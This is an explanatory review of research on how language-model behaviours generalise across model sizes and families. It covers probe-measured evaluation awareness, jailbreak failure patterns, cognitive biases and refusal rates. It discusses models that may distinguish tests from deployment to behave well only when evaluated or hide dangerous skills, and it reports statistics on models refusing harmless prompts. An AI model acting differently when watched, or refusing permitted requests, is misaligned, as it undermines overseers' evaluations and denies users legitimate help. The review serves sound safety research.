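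Evaluation awareness is information inside a model that distinguishes tests from real use. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that can tell the two apart could behave well only during tests, or hide a dangerous skill until after release. It isn't a behaviour, since a model may have this information and never act on it.

### Reading it from a model's internal activity

Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't work well, because the question itself suggests a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked at internal activity instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a direction in the space of these numbers.

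To find the direction, Nguyen and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer. For example, both prompts in a pair might ask whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" chosen in one and "no" in the other. They then subtracted one average from the other:

v = (mean activation on the test side) − (mean activation on the deployment side)

They scaled v to length one, then scored each new prompt by projecting each token's activations onto v and averaging the results. Each layer has its own probe, which gives one score per prompt.

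The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well such scores separate two groups. It is the probability that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, and both 1 and 0 mean perfect separation, with the order reversed at 0.

A probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.816 on test and deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. A random direction scored 0.517 and prompt length alone scored 0.584, so the probe detected more than length.

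### The proposed law

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied this method to instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across four families, and that researchers can use this law to forecast the awareness of larger models.

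For each model they took the layer with the best probe and measured how far its AUROC was from 0.5. A power law for this distance would be

|AUROC − 0.5| = c·N^k

where N is the parameter count and c and k are constants. The paper gives no values for c or k and no measure of fit. The evidence is a smoothed trend line through a scatter plot, with size on a logarithmic scale. Many formulas would produce a rising line there, and without an exponent nobody can make the forecast.

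A power law also can't continue forever, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If k were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, each tenfold increase in size would multiply the distance by about 1.26. Starting from Nguyen and colleagues' 0.816 at 70 billion parameters, the law would reach perfect separation at about 7 trillion and predict impossible scores beyond that.

The abstract counts 15 models, but the paper names only ten in the four families:

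| Family | Developer | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Phi-3 | Microsoft | 3.6B, 14B |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8B, 70B |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20B |

The other five may be the Qwen models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested and then excluded, but they don't explain the count.

GPT-OSS was tested at only one size, so it gives no trend. Even its AUROC at that size is uncertain, because it was substantially higher with the default chat template (the standard formatting around a conversation) than with two alternatives. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 were each tested at two sizes, which is enough to show whether AUROC rises or falls with size but not whether the trend curves. Only Gemma 3 had enough sizes to show the shape of the trend, and its largest model was an outlier within the family.

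### The family left out

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because of "anomalous awareness patterns", which they connected with reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. In their appendix, Qwen's scores did not rise with size, and its best probes were at different depths from those of other families, often in late layers.

They disclosed the exclusion and published the results, so readers can check what was left out. But one of their reasons for thinking Qwen abnormal was that it broke the trend they were testing. They had also originally planned to include Qwen. The abstract of their forum post, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, still describes a plan to study "the Qwen and LLaMA families".

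Chaudhary and colleagues also treated similar anomalies differently. The best probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was at layer 2, and the best one for the largest Gemma 3 model was at layer 3. They noticed the similarity and suggested a shared cause in architecture or training, but kept Gemma 3 in the main analysis.

An exclusion like this can triple the chance that four reported families all rise by luck. Suppose size has no general effect, so each family is equally likely to rise or fall. The chance that four families chosen in advance all rise is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If researchers test five families and may drop one that falls, they can report four rising families whenever at least four of the five rise. The chance of that is 6 in 32, or about 19%. The exclusion also hides the spread of slopes between families, which anyone predicting a new family needs to know.

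### The retest on 11 models

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same probe method and benchmark on Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. He also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 benchmark prompts came from a test or from real use. Half came from each, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at its last layer.

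| Model | Best probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
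| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5, evaluation awareness rises with size, drops at 7 billion parameters and then partly recovers. Testing only the 0.5B and 3B models would have shown a clear rise, and testing only the 3B and 7B models a clear fall. A straight line fitted to all six sizes is almost flat, with a slope of about −0.01 per tenfold increase in parameters. In Gemma 2, evaluation awareness falls with each increase in size, by about 0.15 per tenfold increase in parameters.

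Some of these changes could be noise. With 200 prompts of each kind, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.05, by a standard approximation. Qwen's drop from 0.792 to 0.690 is probably real, and so is Gemma 2's overall fall. Qwen's recovery after 7 billion parameters is less certain.

To check the contamination explanation, Manek also gave each model the first 60% of 50 benchmark questions and compared its continuation with the real ending. A model that had memorised the questions should reproduce them, but the overlap was low for all 11 models, between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen did not stand out. The benchmark's text was also harder for the models to predict than similar text from the same dataset, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. These checks can't rule out that Qwen's training data included a lot about AI testing in general, but they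 weaken the case for excluding Qwen, since according to Manek the earlier contamination evidence came from mathematics benchmarks.

### What models say when asked

The probe scores poorly predicted how well the models did when asked. The two Qwen models with the highest probe scores, at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when asked, while the 14-billion-parameter model did best. The two measures correlate at about −0.73 across the six Qwen sizes, but six models are too few for this to be strong evidence. In Gemma 2, the two measures fell together. The smallest Llama model had the highest probe AUROC of all the models and was close to chance when asked, but only 60% of its replies were usable.

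In Qwen, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size while the probe scores stayed roughly flat, so even the direction of the size trend depends on the measure.

A larger study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), also found little connection between probe scores and how well models could judge whether chat transcripts came from tests. The correlation across 37 models from seven families was −0.11, which is not significant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with whether a model's output mentioned a test. The strongest rank correlation, at any layer of any of its six models, was below 0.19. A law for probe scores would therefore not be a law for what models say, let alone for the "deceptive behavior" that Chaudhary and colleagues hoped to forecast.

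### How a rising line can hide falling families

Suppose three developers each release two models, with these invented AUROCs:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1B: 0.62 | 2B: 0.59 |
| B | 10B: 0.70 | 20B: 0.67 |
| C | 100B: 0.78 | 200B: 0.75 |

In every family the larger model scores lower, by about 0.10 per tenfold increase in size. Yet a single line fitted through all six points rises by about 0.07 per tenfold increase. Perhaps developers that can afford very large models also post-train them more thoroughly, which raises the score. If so, the line rises because of differences between developers, and a developer that enlarged its own model would see the score fall.

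The slope of a line through pooled data is a weighted average:

pooled slope = w·(slope between families) + (1 − w)·(average slope within families)

The weight w is the share of the variation in log size that lies between families. Here it is about 97%, because the families' model sizes are far apart and each family covers a narrow range. At that weight, the between-family slope of +0.08 far outweighs the within-family slope of −0.10. If each developer had released only one model, w would be 100% and there would be no way to detect the fall within families.

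Manek argues that the original law rested on this kind of sparse coverage, typically one or two sizes per family. That is true of three of the four families, but Gemma 3 had five sizes. For a straight line fitted to the ten named models, w would be only about 29%, while Gemma 3's own slope would have a weight of about 57% and Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 would share the remaining 14%. The original study is therefore closer to a study of Gemma 3 with a few other models added than to a comparison of four families.

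Pooling alone doesn't explain why the two studies disagree either, because a single line fitted to Manek's 11 models falls by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in size. At least part of the disagreement must come from the choice of families or from some difference in how the studies scored them.

### Why the retest doesn't establish a fall

Manek tested none of the four original families. He tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The only family in both studies is Qwen 2.5, and in both its scores don't rise steadily with size. These results are enough to refute a universal law, since one well-measured exception can do that, but the rise in Gemma 3 could still be real.

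Nayan and colleagues' figures suggest that trends may differ between two generations of Google's models, or within one generation before and after post-training. On part of the same benchmark, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models scored 0.680 at 1 billion parameters, 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion. The base models showed no such rise, scoring 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696.

The evidence for a fall in Gemma 2 is weaker. Nayan and colleagues found a slight rise, from 0.687 to 0.707, between the instruction-tuned models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, whereas Manek found a drop of almost 0.10. But their Llama 3.2 scores of 0.860 and 0.696 almost match Manek's.

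One possible cause is the way each study chose its best layer. Manek took the layer with the highest AUROC, while Chaudhary and colleagues took the one farthest from 0.5. Suppose a model's AUROC ranges from 0.20 to 0.59 across its layers. Manek's rule gives 0.59, barely above chance, while the other rule picks the layer at 0.20, which is as far from chance as 0.80. Manek warns that the sign of his probe scores has no fixed meaning, because he built the probes from answer tokens and then applied them to whole prompts. A large Gemma 2 model with a strong but reversed signal would therefore look unaware under his rule. Heidari and colleagues did find AUROCs below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

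Both rules also pick the best layer using the same prompts that provide the final score. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck, which slightly biases the results towards a rise with size.

Small changes in format also change the scores. Nayan and colleagues ran each Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off, which changes the prompt format but not the model's weights. The 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.778 with the mode on and 0.727 with it off. This gap of 0.051 is half the drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters in Qwen 2.5. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer moved from 6 to 33, which is also a reason to be cautious about Manek's main finding that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow.

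All of these scores come from a single benchmark, and the trend may not hold for other prompts. Nayan and colleagues also tried prompts that separate purpose from format, so that some real requests look like exam questions. On these prompts, the same instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models scored 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728, so their scores no longer rose with size.

Probes may not detect awareness of a test at all. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to separate exam-style benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When she rewrote real users' requests as exam-style questions, a probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on data that mixed format and purpose reduced this error to 7.2%. Her probes were trained differently from those in the two size studies, so her result doesn't apply directly to them. But if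 those probes also respond to format, the disputed size trend could reflect how models of different sizes represent multiple-choice questions.

Manek's largest model had 32 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest in the original study. His behavioural results may also be specific to his prompt. Gemma 2 27B was close to chance with that prompt, but the instruction-tuned version was among the best in Nayan and colleagues' transcript test, with an AUROC of 0.693. Across all models in that test, scores rose by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning mattered more, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a family.

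### Enough families and enough sizes

Adding families helps predict a new one only if each family's slope is reasonably well measured. In the random-slope model from the first section, a family tested at one size provides no information about the spread of slopes, and a family tested at two neighbouring sizes provides very little.

If each AUROC has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, close to the sampling error for 400 prompts, the slope from Phi-3's two sizes would have a standard error of about 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters. With Qwen 2.5's six sizes, the standard error would be about 0.02. Phi-3's standard error is as large as the average trend that Nayan and colleagues found in their transcript test, so its AUROC could easily appear to rise with size when it was really flat.

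Researchers who want to claim a law across families should therefore fit each family separately before fitting a common line, and decide which families to exclude before seeing how the scores change with size. If they discover contamination later, they can report the trend with and without the affected family. In this case, including Qwen would have changed the conclusion from a law across families to a trend in some of them.

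Heidari and colleagues repeated the original claim in August 2026, two months after Manek's retest, citing Chaudhary and colleagues for the statement that evaluation awareness "appears to scale with model size".

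## Which part of training a behaviour follows: experiments on refusals and cognitive biases

The studies so far compared finished model families, which differ in data, architecture and post-training, as well as by chance. When sycophancy rose with size in Llama 3 and fell in OLMo 2, the comparison could not show which of these differences was responsible. Other researchers have trained their own models, changing one part of the training at a time. Their results suggest how similar two models' training has to be for a finding about one to hold for the other, which depends on whether the finding is about how often a model fails or which prompts make it fail.

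### 150 models with the same safety training

The largest of these experiments concerns jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get round a model's safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second model trained in the same way would fail on the same prompts.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with 1 billion parameters. It covers 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each. The three runs use the same data and settings but different seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the data. They post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, using instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, followed by DPO, to produce 150 chat models. The two versions of each model differ only in the order of the post-training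 examples.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated classifier marked which answers were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that aren't refusals. Two models have the same prompt pattern if their failure rates rise and fall together across the prompts.

Failure rates correlated at 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Changing the run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets. For one dataset, Chang and colleagues also tested smaller models, and changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million.

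### Correcting for noise

These correlations include a correction for noise. With only 20 answers per prompt, a model with a true failure rate of 50% could easily score 40% or 60%, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To measure the noise, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the failure rates from each half. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of all 20 answers is

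ρ = 2h/(1 + h)

The corrected correlation between models a and b is the raw correlation r divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

r / √(ρ_a·ρ_b)

For example, twelve models trained on one of the datasets had reliabilities of around 0.945. Pairs from the same pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930, which rises to 0.984 when divided by 0.945 to correct for noise. Noise therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between 0.930 and a perfect correlation. For pairs from different runs, the correction raises the correlation from 0.767 to only about 0.81. Most of the gap between 0.767 and a perfect correlation remains, so the difference between pretraining runs is real.

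The correction removes random noise but not the classifier's mistakes. The average failure rate was 52.8% according to the classifier's labels, but 27.8% after an adjustment based on human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. With these labels, models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, although the uncorrected gap was smaller than with the classifier's labels (0.156 versus 0.203).

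### How much of a jailbreak result carries over

Much of the 0.811 correlation reflects how difficult the prompts are for any model. Most models refuse the plainest requests and fail on the most effective disguises. Of the prompts, 1,212 combine one of 91 disguises with one of 300 requests, so Chang and colleagues could estimate the average effect of each disguise and each request and subtract both. After this subtraction, the failure rates correlated at 0.946 between models from the same run, but only 0.421 between models from different runs on the same data and 0.365 between models trained on different data.

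This limits what a safety team can learn from one model. The most effective disguise against one model was also the most effective against the other in 67% of pairs of models from the same training run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A rough list of dangerous prompts transfers much better. On the 10% of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another run on the same data failed only about 7% less often than the first.

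The prompt pattern also seems to transfer poorly between sizes. Chang and colleagues compared models trained on one of the datasets with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which had gone through the same kind of post-training. The correlation with OLMo 2 was 0.672 for their own 1-billion-parameter models, 0.438 at 300 million and 0.318 at 150 million. This decline may partly be because the small models fail on most prompts, which leaves less variation to correlate. The average failure rate, as measured by the classifier, was 78% at 150 million parameters, 70% at 300 million and 49% at 1 billion.

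### Repeating a run with the same seed

Reusing the seed does not reproduce the prompt pattern. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models two more times with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the data were the same. Chat models built on different runs from this seed correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for chat models built on runs with different seeds.

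In a separate test, runs with the same seed already differed after one training step, probably because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. These tiny differences grew, and by the end of pretraining the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

Two chat models therefore share a detailed prompt pattern if they come from the same base model. Publishing the data, code and seed is not enough to recreate that base model, which is a problem for outside researchers who hope to study a closed model by training an open copy.

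### How often a model fails and where it fails

The pretraining dataset had little effect on the prompt pattern but a larger effect on the average failure rate. Across the 150 models, the dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the base model within each dataset for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%.

These results are compatible because a correlation ignores the average. The failure rates below are invented:

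| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 45% |

A and B have a correlation of 1, although B fails 20 points more often. A and C fail equally often but have a correlation of −1. If a pretraining dataset raises a model's failure rate by a similar amount on every prompt, the average rises but the pattern across prompts stays the same. If chance in pretraining raises the failure rate on some prompts and lowers it on others, the pattern changes and the average changes less.

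The shares for the level are too uncertain to show whether the dataset or the pretraining run matters more. The 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a different classifier, the dataset accounted for 23% and the base model for 49%. On harmless prompts, the shares were 12% and 72%. But in all three analyses, chance in pretraining and post-training together accounted for at least half of the variance.

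Comparing one model from each dataset is an unreliable way to compare the datasets. In the main analysis, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between datasets, 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between orders of the post-training examples. A single model's score, used as an estimate for its dataset, therefore has a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.1²), or about 3.4 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the result was the reverse of the order found with the full set of models in 23.4% of cases. More prompts or answers would hardly help, because sampling the answers contributed only 0.15 points.

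A study of one model family has the same problem at every size if the developer has released only one pretraining run per size. In the first section's invented example, raising the noise in each score from 2 points to 3.4 would raise the standard error of the slope from 1.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters to about 2.1. A slope of +8 would still be clearly above zero, but a slope of +3 would not. Nobody knows whether runs vary this much in larger models. Repeating runs at larger sizes is expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model once took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

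### Different safety examples

The 150 models all had the same post-training recipe, so comparing them cannot show how much that recipe matters. In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples, about 13% of the instruction-tuning data, with an equal number of examples from other public datasets. They left everything else unchanged, including DPO. The first three rows of the table are averages over all 25 pretraining datasets, and the last two rows come from one dataset.

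| Pretraining | Safety examples | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Same run | Same | 0.984 |
| Different runs, same data | Same | 0.811 |
| Different runs, different data | Same | 0.779 |
| Same run | Different | 0.558 |
| Different runs, same data | Different | 0.470 |

Two models built on the same base model with different safety examples had less similar prompt patterns than two models that shared only their post-training. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the correlation between the first two would stay above 0.811. It was 0.558, so they limited their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

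The average failure rate also fell, from 49% to 25% in models pretrained on one dataset, from 52% to 36% on another, and from 52% to 38% on a third.

Most of the change in the pattern came from prompts similar to the examples that Chang and colleagues had removed. The jailbreaks came from two sources, one of which had also supplied some of the original safety examples. On prompts from that source, models with the same base model but different safety examples correlated at 0.390. On prompts from the other source, they correlated at 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for different pretraining runs with the same safety examples. This suggests that safety examples largely determine which prompts of a familiar kind a model refuses, while the base model has more influence on unfamiliar ones. However, the experiment used only one replacement dataset, and the split by source was not planned in advance.

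The experiment also shows why the 49%, 32% and 19% are not general weights for pretraining and post-training. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the researchers varied it, and the 19% covers only the order of the post-training examples. Suppose half of the 150 models had received the new safety examples, and their average failure rate had fallen by 18 points, the mean of the three drops. The choice of safety examples would then add 81 squared points (9²) to the existing variance of about 24. It would account for 77% of the new total, and the pretraining dataset's share would fall from about half to 12%.

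### The last text before post-training

Shares of variance also assume that pretraining and post-training have separate effects that add up. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that the same post-training can affect two similar models differently. They made six versions of a partly pretrained OLMo model with 1 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% as much text as the model had already seen. One version ended with ordinary web text and another with text about safety, including harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts.

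After identical instruction tuning, the versions were within about one point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. Lu and colleagues then applied identical DPO with general preference data, and all the versions refused fewer harmful requests, with refusals falling by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version. Reinforcement learning on a mathematical task produced a similar difference between the two. This protection depended on the safety text coming last, and it almost disappeared when that text was a few hundredths of a percent of the pretraining data.

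A developer who tested these models after instruction tuning would have considered them interchangeable. Matching scores at one stage of training are therefore weak evidence that two models will still match after the next stage.

### Swapping instruction datasets

Unlike these experiments, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) directly compares a change of base model with a change of ordinary instruction data. It covers 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Each test compares a neutral question with one that contains a trigger. In the anchoring test, for example, the model is asked how much of a resource to allocate, and the trigger is an earlier question about whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the trigger shifted the answer in the direction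 typical of people.

They chose two base models that instruction tuning had affected in opposite ways. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Instruction tuning had raised the score on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5-11B but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo-7B. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more. Its score had risen from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 and fallen from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo. Either the base models or their instruction datasets could have caused these differences.

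Itzhak and colleagues therefore tuned each base model separately on Flan, which had been used for FLAN-T5, and on Tulu-2, which had been used for OLMo and consists mainly of conversations with an assistant. They ran each of the four combinations with three seeds. The table gives the average scores for three of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
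|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Switching the base model changes the average belief bias score by about 0.3, while switching the instruction dataset changes it by less than 0.01. The framing effect, a change of answer when the same facts are worded differently, also follows the base model. The endowment effect, valuing something more because one owns it, fits this pattern less well, because switching the instruction dataset changed OLMo's score by 0.40, more than changing the seed did.

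To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which models lay close together. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each model is

(b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from models in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing. The average was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction dataset, and 0.014 at random. An algorithm that was free to choose its own two groups also scored 0.104.

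Bias patterns therefore follow the base model more than the instruction data, but the groups overlap heavily. The average distance was 1.18 between models that shared a base model and 1.33 between those that didn't, a difference of only 11%. When Itzhak and colleagues scored each scenario separately, grouping by instruction dataset was also statistically significant, so the instruction data had some effect.

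The result doesn't show which part of pretraining matters. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture, size and data, and each comes from a single pretraining run. The three seeds repeat only the instruction tuning, so adding more seeds would still leave only two base models to compare. Some of the apparent effect of pretraining data could be chance, as most of the difference in jailbreak patterns was.

The tuning was also weaker than a developer's. Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, using just 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. When they tuned T5 this way on its original dataset, it had a belief-bias score of 0.10, far from the original chat model's 0.50. Full post-training might have moved the models further from their base models.

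A check on six models built by other teams avoids this problem. Three were based on Llama 2 and three on Mistral, and each was fully tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping by base model again gave a higher silhouette score than grouping by dataset, 0.096 against 0.014. This agrees with the main experiment but adds little statistical evidence, because six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best division would turn up by chance one time in ten.

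### An audit that credits post-training

A survey of finished chat models seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used four sets of prompts to measure how often each of 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost unrelated across models, with a correlation of −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that refusal behaviour is stable within a family across generations and sizes, and that post-training objectives probably shape it more than architecture or size does.

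The audit is observational. Models from one developer usually share both pretraining and post-training methods, so stable behaviour within a family could come from either.

The evidence for stability is also thin. Al Hasan and Biswas tested the family effect statistically and got p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and p = 0.14 for unsafe answers, both short of the usual 0.05. The refusal result matches a comparison of just six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one set of harmless prompts, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6%, while Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 refused 3.2%, 2.7% and 3.3%. The test divides the variation between families by the variation within them:

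F = 88.8/15.5 = 5.73

With so few models, F would have to exceed 7.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Nearly all of the variation within families comes from Llama, whose refusals more than doubled and then halved across the three generations, while Qwen's were stable. When Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama's trend, they quote the rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 but not the much higher one for Llama 3.

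The largest Llama model weakens the pattern further. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters refused 2.0% of the same harmless prompts, less than any of the five Qwen models. It is from a later generation than the smaller Llama models, so its lower refusal rate may not be an effect of size. Someone who tested only the smaller Llama models would still have greatly overestimated how often the largest one refuses these prompts.

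Two models that the audit treats as members of different families provide stronger evidence for the role of post-training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model is a Qwen 2.5 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it shares a base model with Qwen's own chat model of that size. On one set of harmful prompts, the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers 15.7% of the time and the Qwen model never did. The exact rates are uncertain because the audit's two automated judges often disagreed about what counted as unsafe. Their scores for unsafe answers correlated at only 0.36 across models, compared with 0.99 for refusals of harmless prompts. But the difference is large, and pretraining can't explain it.

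### How far the results conflict

The three main studies answer different questions, which removes much of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Behaviour | Model sizes | What varied | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Failing to refuse jailbreaks | 150 million to 1 billion | Pretraining data, pretraining run, order of post-training examples; safety examples in a smaller test | Prompt pattern and level |
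| Itzhak and colleagues | 32 cognitive biases | 7 and 11 billion | Base model, instruction data, tuning seed | Pattern of scores across biases |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones unsafely | 7 to 72 billion | Nothing; they compared finished models | Level |

Chang and colleagues' main result is that the pretraining run matters more than the pretraining data when post-training is the same. This doesn't contradict the audit, which compares models with very different post-training. In their test, new safety examples substantially changed both the level and the pattern without any change in pretraining, which supports the audit's explanation.

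The findings on cognitive biases are harder to reconcile with the audit, because they suggest that biases depend more on the base model than on instruction tuning. The results may differ because developers train models directly on when to refuse, whereas neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was designed to teach a model how to respond to anchors or framing. Post-training may largely determine the behaviours that its examples cover and leave others closer to the base model. Sycophancy fits this account only partly, because Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 gave in to bare objections at similar rates after the same preference training, although few of the training examples dealt with such objections.

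The outcomes also differ, because Itzhak and colleagues compared patterns across biases while the audit compared average rates. A change in instruction data could raise or lower most biases together without changing which ones are strongest. All of Itzhak and colleagues' models had instruction tuning but no preference training, so their experiment leaves out a stage that can greatly change refusals.

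A finding about refusals is therefore more likely to carry over between models trained on similar safety examples than between models that share a base model. A shared base model is probably the better guide for behaviours that post-training doesn't address. Predicting exactly which prompts will cause a failure seems to require both similar safety examples and a shared base model. These rules are tentative, because no study has measured refusals and cognitive biases in the same set of models. The experiments also don't show which part of training controls a size trend or its turning point. Finding that out would require changing the post-training at several sizes of more than one family.

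Part of this gap would be easy to fill. Chang and colleagues have released the chat models they trained, so other researchers could run the cognitive bias tests on them and see whether the biases also change from one pretraining run to the next.

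## Predicting one model from many others: abilities compared with tendencies

Experiments that train new models can show which part of the training method matters, but few researchers can afford to run them. A cheaper approach is to collect the scores of many finished models and look for a pattern that predicts the scores of another. This works well for abilities, such as answering exam questions or writing code, even across model families. For tendencies, it can sometimes predict which situations bring out a behaviour, but it is much worse at predicting how often the behaviour occurs.

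### From test scores to shared abilities

The best evidence for generalising across families comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The paper starts from the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

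They summarised the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. All the tests contribute to the first component, so it roughly represents general ability. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

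The next step links these abilities to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. Within a family f, a model's abilities S rise in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute C:

S = θ_f·log(C) + ν_f

The slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. For the first component, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family.

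The last step links abilities to a target task, such as unscrambling words:

accuracy = h·σ(β·S + α)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The weights β measure how much each ability matters for the task, α reflects how hard the task is, and h is a scaling factor that came out as 1 in most fits. All three are the same for every family.

In an invented example, β·S + α equals 2·log10(C) − 46 in family A and log10(C) − 22 in family B, and h is 1.

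| Training compute (operations) | Accuracy in family A | Accuracy in family B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 12% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 73% |
| 10²⁴ | 88% | 88% |

The two families follow different curves when accuracy is plotted against compute, with B's lead disappearing at 10²⁴ operations, but they follow the same curve when accuracy is plotted against ability. A researcher who has run the target task only on family A can therefore predict B's accuracy after measuring B's abilities with ordinary tests. Each family needs its own slopes only for a few shared abilities, rather than for every test as in the random-slope model from the first section.

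### Predictions for stronger models

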